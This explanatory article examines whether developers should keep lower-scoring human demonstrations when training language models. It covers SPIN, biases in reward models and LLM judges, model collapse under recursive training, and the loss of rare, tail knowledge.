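# Keeping weaker human demonstrations in training to prevent model collapse and homogenization

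## What does it mean to keep human answers that a model can outscore?

A human demonstration is an answer that a person writes to a prompt so that a language model can learn from it. For the first year or two that developers trained chat assistants this way, only people could write good enough answers. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), models wrote far better answers than people by the time of GPT-4. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to discard the human answers.

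The case for keeping human answers that a model can outscore is that even mediocre human text may slow model collapse and homogenization. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when models train on model output over several generations. Homogenization occurs when answers become alike, within one model or across several.

### How a model learns to answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, a base version of Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president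 of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, an assistant model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that difference. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists of prompts with example answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the training loss. Everything in the answer becomes a target, including its tone, length and mistakes.

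Later stages use comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label on the better one. A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. In the usual version, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Reward models, people, and language models instructed to grade can all act as judges. Lambert puts the cost of one comparison at a dollar or more for a human and under a cent for a model, so model judges do much of the scoring, although they have biases, such as favouring their own answers.

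In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty often discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model, a frozen copy usually saved at the end of supervised fine-tuning. Because the model is now trained to score well and no longer to reproduce particular texts, it can learn to write better answers than any in the demonstration set.

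### Self-play and the sample that is too good

SPIN, a method introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), shows what can go wrong when human answers stay in training as the fixed standard. It was designed to get more out of a demonstration set without paying for new labels. A model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning writes its own answer to each prompt in the set. SPIN then forms preference pairs, always marking the dataset's answer as preferred and the model's as rejected. After training on these pairs, the updated model writes new answers and the process repeats.

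Write h for the dataset answer, s for the sample, and old and new for the probabilities that the model assigns before and after the update. The loss for one pair is then

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = λ · log[new(h) / old(h)] − λ · log[new(s) / old(s)]

The loss falls as the new model makes h more likely, and s less likely, than the old model did. The constant λ controls how far the model moves in one round. Using 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. More supervised fine-tuning on data from the same source added less than a point.

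The answers that the paper treats as human in that experiment came from UltraChat200k, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. Chen and colleagues also found that those answers remained better than the model's samples. The result therefore concerns a small model catching up with a stronger one, and provides little evidence about training a strong model on weaker human demonstrations.

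The formula itself is more informative for that second situation, because nothing in it measures quality. The label depends on where an answer came from. In the ideal update that Chen and colleagues derive, each answer's probability is multiplied by (data / old) raised to the power 1/λ, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Here "data" is the answer's frequency in the demonstration set, and "old" is its probability under the model before the update. Suppose 20% of the human answers to a coding question are correct, and 60% of the model's are. With λ = 1, one ideal round takes the model from 60% correct to 20%, so training that works as intended makes the model worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their closing discussion, writing that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model.

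Zeng and colleagues say that always preferring the demonstration is reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. In their own run of SPIN, the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round and then dropped to 3.29 after the second. The data again came from UltraChat, so weak human answers do not explain the drop. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure that may explain it. When the sample and the dataset answer coincide, the two terms of m cancel. The loss is then constant, so every possible model minimises it and training has no direction. Wang, Sun and colleagues add a second comparison, with samples from the initial model, so that some contrast remains after the first has vanished.

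SPIN also has trouble when the model's sample is only as good as the human demonstration. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) applied the method to spreadsheet formulas, where SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 return the same total. Plain SPIN may reward the short form and penalise the long one in one training example, then do the reverse in the next. Xie ran every sampled formula and gave full weight as a rejected answer only to those that ran and returned a wrong result. Samples that returned the right result in a different form got at most a quarter of that weight. This version produced correct results 87.1% of the time on the main benchmark, 6.0 percentage points more than supervised fine-tuning alone. But it requires a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and no such program exists for a condolence letter or career advice.

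### What developers do with the old answers

A developer whose model outscores its human demonstrations can drop them and train on model-written answers. The developer can also keep some of them, so that people wrote a certain fraction of the training set (the human share). A third option is to use the human answers only as a reference, by training one model on them, freezing it, and penalizing the new model for departing from it. SPIN doesn't fit neatly into any of these options because it treats the human answer as the winner of every comparison, which assumes much more about the answer's quality than keeping it as one example among many.

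For supervised fine-tuning, current practice leans heavily towards dropping weaker human answers. Lambert judges that synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, has largely replaced human data there, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of real conversations, sampled several answers to each from another company's model, GLM-5, and used a reward model to pick the best. Two other open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated most of the fine-tuning data for *K2-Horizon* (2026). Developers also replace answers from weaker models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1.

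Some training data still come from people. The Nemotron data include human-written prompts, parallel translations, and open-source hardware designs, which serve as the correct answers for design tasks. No Robots, a human-written dataset, supplies 9,500 of the 939,344 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture, or about 1%, according to the counts in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026). People matter more outside demonstrations. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that benchmarks and their correct answers still require human work.

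Pretraining practice is more divided. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a model to rephrase web pages, then mixes the results with original web text to avoid training on model output alone. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small model pretrained entirely on synthetic text. That model beat two others of the same size and design, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended tasks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, calls human and machine text "complements rather than substitutes" and warns that synthetic data tend to lack diversity. The two findings are compatible, since a benchmark average can rise even as diversity falls.

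### Score and coverage

Advocates of human text claim that it shows many different ways of answering the same prompt. They also claim that it contains facts, words and views from the tail of the distribution, which a model seldom produces on its own. Finally, they value it as a record of how people write and act, which can be used to check a model or keep it from drifting. A judge who scores answers one at a time can miss all of these benefits.

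In an invented example, a hundred people are asked how to cut a heating bill. They suggest ten approaches, with ten people choosing each, and for every approach five answers score 8 out of 10 and five score 4. A model then writes a hundred answers that all score 8, but fifty are about insulation and fifty are about the thermostat, two of the ten approaches people suggested.

| Training set | Average score | Approaches present | Effective number of approaches |
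|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human answers | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 model answers | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Both sets together | 7 | 10 | 6.8 |
| The better 50 human answers | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The model's average score is two points higher than the human answers'. But a tenant who may not touch the walls and has already turned the heating down will find nothing useful in its hundred answers, while a clumsy human paragraph about thick curtains or a government grant might help. The last row shows that average score and coverage can change independently, since discarding the weaker half of the human answers raises their average to the model's level without reducing coverage. Real data will rarely divide so neatly. More coverage also isn't always better, because some of the ten approaches it counts may be bad advice.

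Researchers measure variety in several ways, and the results need not agree. The simplest measure is word overlap, which is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, averaged over all pairs. "Open the window" and "open the door" share two of four words, an overlap of 0.5. Low overlap suggests variety, but two paraphrases of one idea can also have low overlap. Sentence embeddings partly address this. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and variety is measured as the average distance between answers. That distance may still reflect topic more than reasoning.

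The effective number of distinct answers, in the last column of the table, comes closest to the ordinary idea of coverage. Someone first sorts the answers into groups, so that answers in the same group count as the same. If p is the share of answers in a group, the effective number is exp(−Σ p · log p), summed over the groups with natural logarithms. Ten equal groups give 10, but two groups that split 90 to 10 give only 1.4 because the second is rare. The result depends on the sorting, and two careful people may group the same answers differently.

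None of these measures compares a model with people. For that the standard tool is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it generally changes when they swap places. In the heating example, suppose the model gives each of the eight neglected approaches a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest equally between the two it uses most. The divergence is then about 3.4 from the human distribution to the model's and about 1.6 in the other direction. The first figure is large because people often take approaches that the model almost never takes. The second is smaller because people also fairly often take the approaches that the model takes often.

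Training uses both directions of the divergence. Lambert shows that the loss in supervised fine-tuning equals D(data‖model) plus a constant that depends only on the data, so it heavily penalizes a model for assigning low probability to something its demonstrators did. The penalty in reinforcement learning normally uses D(model‖reference), which penalizes the model for writing what the reference model would hardly ever write, but much less for no longer writing what the reference model would.

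## Does a lower score mean that the human answer is worse?

A human answer can score low because it is wrong or careless, but a correct answer can also score low because it is short, plainly formatted or unusual. Suppose two people answer the earlier question about cutting a heating bill. One claims that opening the windows in winter saves gas, and the other writes two clumsy lines about thick curtains. A model writes 300 tidy words about insulation, and a judge gives the model an 8 and both people a 4. Discarding both human answers because of their scores would rid the training set of a false claim, but it would also remove sound advice that the model seldom gives.

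Human judges have trouble separating these cases too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in model outputs while another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The annotators easily noticed when a model had refused to answer, but checking facts took them much more effort. A rater who doesn't check the facts has to judge by what is visible at a glance, such as length, layout and tone.

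### Length and confidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers win a disproportionate share of comparisons in preference datasets. A reward model trained on those labels can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Model judges may favour length more than human judges do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversation, the measured bias towards longer responses was 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for language models. Some of this preference may be justified, because a longer response can contain more useful material.

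*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separated length from content by asking five reward models to choose between a right and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems, while varying the length of the right answer. The right answers averaged 171 words in one condition, and in the other a language model had padded them to an average of 477. An older reward model did no better than chance with the ordinary answers, but usually chose the right answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long right one. Whether a short human answer loses points for its length therefore depends on which reward model scores it.

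Hedging also lowers scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it expressed doubt. A human answer that admits uncertainty can therefore score lower than a language model's answer that doesn't.

### Model judges and human text

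In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models favour text that language models wrote, using descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

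*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the counts and found that the five models shared a preference for model-written text in general, with little sign that each favoured its own writing. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than the rest of the results would predict, and the 95% interval, from −0.8 to 4.6 points, includes zero. In that setting, switching to another company's judge would do little to make the human descriptions win more often.

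Other findings of self-preference shrink under a stricter comparison. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On average, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing it through response style and post-training data.

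The disadvantage for human text is clearer in fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by language models. Human raters and a model judge scored the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote what. The human raters saw little difference, placing the model stories clearly ahead only on authenticity and elaboration. The model judge scored the model stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them a perfect 5 on six, including creativity and originality. Its scores for how surprising the human stories were had almost no correlation with the human raters' scores (0.01). A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that the human stories were weaker, although the human raters had found them about as good.

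Predictable wording may explain part of this pattern. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured the probability each judge assigned to the answers it compared. Judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference for same-family answers by 61%, but the study does not establish whether predictability causes the preference.

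### How training amplifies a preference for familiar text

People also seem to prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it helps to make trained models repetitive. Leaving out a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, they model the reward for an answer y as

reward(y) = usefulness(y) + α · log ref(y)

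Here ref(y) is the probability that a base model gives to the answer, used to measure how typical the text is. The constant α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, the score depends only on usefulness.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Raising an answer's typicality relative to the other answer by two standard deviations increased its predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

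These estimates may overstate the effect of familiarity, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or length, and raters may have good reason to care about both. In the four additional datasets, the pairs were not even matched for correctness.

Reinforcement learning can turn a weak bias of this kind into a strong one. Training maximises the average reward minus β · D(model‖ref), where β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model, here the base model. The best possible model under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

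ref(y) · exp(reward(y) / β)

Inserting the biased reward turns this into

ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(usefulness(y) / β)

Typicality now counts twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward. Among equally useful answers, training therefore raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to one. If β is small, even a small α makes the exponent large.

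For example, take three equally useful answers with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and set α to 0.1. In a direct comparison, raters with this bias would choose the most familiar answer over the least familiar one about 52% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. The effect on the trained model is much larger:

| Answer | Reference model | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.02 |
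|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| In between | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Least familiar | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |

The example uses an invented α because the measured values can't be put directly into the formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training may not do.

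It is less clear that language models acquire the same bias when they act as judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from base model to finished assistant. At each stage, the model judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point above its base model's. An increase of about five points for the most dissimilar pairs is still consistent with the data. Training did make the models more sensitive to length and to the order of the two stories, so those biases look like the more practical concern for small judges of this kind.

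### Expert and general readers

Readers with different training can disagree about which text is better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and model passages without knowing which was which. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also tested a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned on that author's complete works.

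The table gives the odds ratios. Values above 1 mean readers favoured the model's passages, and values below 1 mean they favoured the human ones.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Model fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Trained writers, match with the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
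| General readers, match with the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

With ordinary prompting, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers thought the models wrote better. If a developer had collected preference pairs from the general readers, many passages that the trained writers considered better would have been labeled as worse. The trained writers also agreed with one another more about quality. Their agreement was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

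The trained writers too preferred the fine-tuned model's passages, which complicates any simple defence of human writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same shift, with the gap between expert and lay verdicts on quality shrinking from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after fine-tuning. Human text made the improvement possible, but that text consisted of books by award-winning authors. The result is therefore good evidence for training on excellent human writing, but little evidence about mediocre demonstrations.

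Results in earlier studies also depended on who judged the writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares these studies and reports that average readers in some experiments preferred model text, even to work by canonical authors such as Shakespeare, while literary experts preferred professional writers. Expert opinion isn't a perfect standard either. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) discusses a test in which three early chat models' ratings of stories had almost no correlation with experts' ratings, but the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.41.

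In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one model, at four stages of its training, continue stories from *The New Yorker* and from two collections of non-professional fiction. Human authors often stay with a subject for several sentences and then change it abruptly. By the end of training, the model's steps from sentence to sentence were 22% less uneven than the human authors' for the *New Yorker* stories. A judge used to smooth prose might mark an intentional abrupt change as a fault. However, the gaps between the model and the human authors were smaller for the non-professional stories, which most human demonstrations probably resemble more closely.

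### When the lower score is deserved

In mathematics, factual questions and programming, researchers can check a judge's choices against the correct answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges. On 500 mathematics problems, in pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. If the same holds when the rival is a person, a judge that is usually right could still reject most of the human solutions that are better than its own.

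Many human texts do contain real errors. According to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), more than 70% of the reference summaries in XSum, a collection of news articles, include information that isn't in the article. The survey also reports problems in crowdsourced datasets.

Human answers can lose their lead quickly, as they did in translation. In the annual WMT competition, annotators mark the errors in both human reference translations and machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the human reference came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and for none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the human segments over those years contained at least one marked error. Because these rankings are based on specific errors, a general preference for long or familiar text is less likely to explain them.

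### Would the human answer still lose on equal terms?

A developer can check whether the human answer would still score lower if both answers had the same length and format and were equally familiar to the judge. Researchers already use similar methods to study judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark that changes one irrelevant feature of an answer while preserving its quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives instructions for rewriting answers, such as replacing jargon with everyday words or making a vague answer concrete at roughly the same length.

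For the heating question, an editor or a model would rewrite the lines about curtains and the 300 words about insulation as two plain paragraphs of equal length, adding no new claims. The judge would then compare them in both orders. If the curtain answer still loses, perhaps because curtains save very little heat, it probably deserved the low score. If it wins or ties, the original score mostly reflected presentation. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so such reversals are plausible.

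Someone has to check the rewrites, since a model may correct a human mistake or drop the one useful detail without flagging the change. Comparing answers at equal length is also unfair when a question needs a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two corrections for length bias that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

Familiarity is harder to equalise, because thick curtains are a less common suggestion than insulation however well someone describes them. A developer with many answer pairs can estimate how much length and base-model probability affect the judge's choices, then check whether human answers still lose more often than those factors predict. Rewriting a short story or a condolence letter in a plain style would remove its voice, which may be the reason to keep the text. For such texts, a better test is to have experienced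 readers compare the originals without knowing who wrote them.

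## What disappears when models are trained repeatedly on model text?

A developer who drops human answers trains the next model on the current model's output, and may do so again with every release. Anything the current model never writes will then be missing from the next model's training data. Researchers usually study this loop under replacement, where each model trains only on the previous model's output and the developer discards all older data, including the human text.

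### Why rare text disappears first

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, attribute the decline to three kinds of error, of which sampling error matters most. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers to the heating question mentions a particular government grant, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. The developer draws 1,000 answers from the model to train the next one. The probability that none mentions the grant is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model writes only what those answers contain, no later generation can recover the grant. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a die that is rolled ten times without landing on 2 and then reweighted to match those rolls, after which it can never land on 2.

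Advice that survives the first round can still be lost in the next. The table shows how this risk builds up when every generation trains on 1,000 answers.

| How often people give the advice | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 answers | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 answers | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 answers | 90% | 97% | 98% |

These figures assume that each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, so all the losses come from chance. If many developers ran the same loop for ten generations, the grant would still appear in one answer per 1,000 on average across the loops, but it would have vanished from about 84% of them and become about six times as common in the others.

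Larger samples protect more of the tail, but not all of it. With a million answers per generation, the grant would survive for a long time, and the 37% risk would instead apply to advice that people give once in a million answers. This fits the theoretical work that *SynthSentry* (2026) summarises, in which collapse cuts off the tail rather than thinning it evenly.

Limited model capacity causes the second kind of error. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can only represent a single bell curve, it will give too much probability to the empty space between them, no matter how much data it is trained on. On its own, this error would occur only once, because the second model could represent the first model's output exactly.

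The third kind comes from imperfect training, which can miss the best fit even when the model can represent it. For example, a model may give a high probability to a phrase people almost never use. It then writes that phrase often, and the next model learns that the phrase is common. Repeated training can therefore add false material in addition to removing what was true.

Shumailov and colleagues also prove that repeated refitting shrinks the variance of a Gaussian, the bell curve described by a mean and a variance, towards zero with probability one. In each generation, n numbers are drawn from the current curve, and the mean and variance estimated from them define the next curve. The variance shrinks even though each estimate of it is correct on average, because the errors multiply. For example, an estimate that is 50% too high followed by one that is 50% too low leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75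 of the original variance. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(n − 1) per generation on average. With 100 numbers per generation, the variance typically drops to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that this collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the earlier data stay in the training set. The variance is correct on average but vanishes in nearly every run, so reporting only the average would hide the collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for looking at single runs, since training many chains of large language models and averaging the results is too expensive.

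### The experiment that made collapse well known

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 115 to 34, which means it was then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

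The researchers then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write 64 tokens to follow each block. These continuations formed an artificial dataset of the same size, on which they trained the next model. They repeated the process up to generation 9 and ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

When the researchers kept none of the original data, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the researchers describe the loss as minor. That version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the human text may not account for the whole difference. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalysed the published curves and found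 its warning signs of collapse in both versions.

In one sample, the models were given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. The generation 0 model continued with a confused paragraph about revival architecture, generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition was the cause by penalising repeated phrases as the models produced text. The resulting models did worse, with about twice the perplexity.

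Later generations mostly produced text that had a high probability under the first model, but they also produced some that the first model would almost never have generated. The researchers attribute this second kind to accumulated errors. The later models therefore have their own tail of unusual text, but it consists largely of mistakes. If we measured variety by simply counting unusual outputs, the coloured jackrabbits would count as a gain.

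The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search favours common text even without repeated training, which makes the cause harder to identify. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, avoided this problem by drawing each token with the probability that the model gave it. Le also left out the human prompts, so no human text could enter through them. Over ten generations, the perplexity of OPT-125m still rose from 47 to 102, and the training text kept only 59% of its rare words, which Le defined as those outside the 1,000 most frequent.

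Le also tested the sampling explanation directly, using trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models lost about four in five rare words over twelve generations of training on their own output, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. A calculation that only resampled word frequencies, much like the table above, predicted the share of surviving words at every generation to within 0.03.

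For OPT-125m, the same calculation predicted that 33% of the rare words would survive, but 59% did. Le's explanation is that every generation started from the same pretrained weights, so the model had already learned many of those words and could produce them again. A word missing from the training answers is lost for good only if the model has no other source for it.

### What happens to words, sentences and meaning

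Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350m, a larger version of the model above, to summarise news, complete scientific abstracts and write stories. For each task, they trained the first model on human examples and each of the next five only on the previous model's output, starting from the same base model each time.

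The table gives three of their measures for human text and for the first and last models. Word variety is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. Structural variety is the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences, and variety of meaning is the average distance between sentence embeddings. For all three, a higher value means more variety.

| Task and measure | People | Model 1 | Model 6 |
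|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, words | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries, structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries, meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts, words | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Scientific abstracts, structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Scientific abstracts, meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories, words | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories, structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
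| Stories, meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Word variety fell in all three tasks, but repeated training was not always the main reason. In stories, it fell 32 points between human writing and the sixth model's output, and 26.4 of those points were already lost with the first model, which had trained only on human stories. Part of that initial loss probably comes from the generation settings, which excluded the least likely words. Variety in the stories' sentence structure, by contrast, fell mostly after the switch to model text.

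Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that variety declined fastest in stories, the task that left the most freedom. Their figures support this for sentence structure, which lost more than half its variety in stories between the first and sixth models. But the share of distinct word sequences fell by only 13% in stories over that period, compared with 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts.

Variety of meaning, measured by embedding distance, hardly changed, and the researchers suggest that training on model text affects form more than content. This may understate the loss of content, because embedding distance partly reflects topic and each output responded to a different news article, paper title or story prompt. Testing whether the less common approaches had survived would require many answers to a single prompt.

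For stories, the researchers also tried two changes to the loop. In one, they added human stories that no earlier model had seen, which made up about a fifth of each later training set. This slowed the decline only slightly. In the other, they removed the 20% of model outputs that a grammar model rated least acceptable. This made the decline steeper, presumably because unusual sentences were more likely to be removed.

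Later studies found declines in more specialised work. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), models from four families trained for five rounds on programs they had written, and all ended below their starting scores on two coding benchmarks. Adding a review step before training changed the size of the drop but did not reliably prevent it. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), later model generations became worse at naming the right diseases and chemicals, and the supplied documents supported fewer of their answers.

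### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

These experiments measured perplexity, rare words, grammar and test scores, and their authors apply the same term to all of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse:

1. a catastrophic rise in average error on real data
2. any rise in that error
3. a rise in that error without limit
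4. a shrinking of variance towards zero
5. a change in how much additional data improves the model
6. the loss or blurring of whole clusters in the data
7. the loss of the tail
8. the appearance of material that the real data would never contain

Only the seventh definition is specifically about the tail. The fourth and sixth are related, since a model without variance has no tail and a rare cluster may be part of the tail. But a model can lose its tail long before it meets either of those two definitions. If the grant disappears from one answer in 1,000, the overall variance barely changes and all the main approaches to heating remain.

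Average loss barely rises when a model becomes much less likely to give a rare answer. If people give an answer once in 1,000 times and the model becomes 100 times less likely to give it, the model's average loss per answer rises by 0.001 × log(100), which is less than 0.005. A developer who watches only that average could easily miss the change.

The definitions can also give opposite verdicts on the same result. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment and found that the models' error rose at first, then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Under the third definition, this result isn't collapse, because the error stopped rising. Shumailov and colleagues called it collapse partly because later models wrote text that the first model would not have produced, which meets the eighth definition.

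How long collapse takes also depends on how it is defined. Rare items start to disappear with the first copy, but it takes much longer until only one possible output remains. In the simple resampling model, the number of generations this takes grows in proportion to the sample size, and with 1,000 answers per generation it is in the thousands. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with the amount of text now available for pretraining, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

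Schaeffer and colleagues also object that replacement is unrealistic for pretraining, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They expect average error to stay under control under accumulation, where new text joins the old. But they still predict that models will lose real tail data, although they don't know how much or how quickly. Their objections therefore leave largely intact the claim about tail loss, which is the part of the collapse argument that matters most for human demonstrations.

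### How rare knowledge is lost

Rare words are easy to count, but they only roughly indicate what a model knows. Le tested knowledge more directly by inventing 2,000 people and assigning each to one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned the 200 best-known people hundreds of times each and the 1,000 most obscure about once each. Each generation of OPT-125m trained on a mixture of sentences from the previous model and new human-style sentences that stated the current facts.

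With 30% new sentences in each generation, the later models correctly stated where 19% of the people lived, compared with 55% for models trained only on new sentences. The result rose to 65% when each generation started from its predecessor's weights instead of the original pretrained ones, because the models kept what they had already learned and added to it.

Keeping the weights was a disadvantage when the facts changed. In one version, each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations. The models that kept their weights named an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the models that started afresh. Le also trained both kinds on abstracts of language research written after OPT's pretraining, again with 30% human text. Both kinds became worse at predicting rare words in particular than models trained only on human abstracts, and the decline was larger for those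 that kept their weights. Continuing from old weights can thus preserve newly taught facts while losing rarer knowledge from pretraining.

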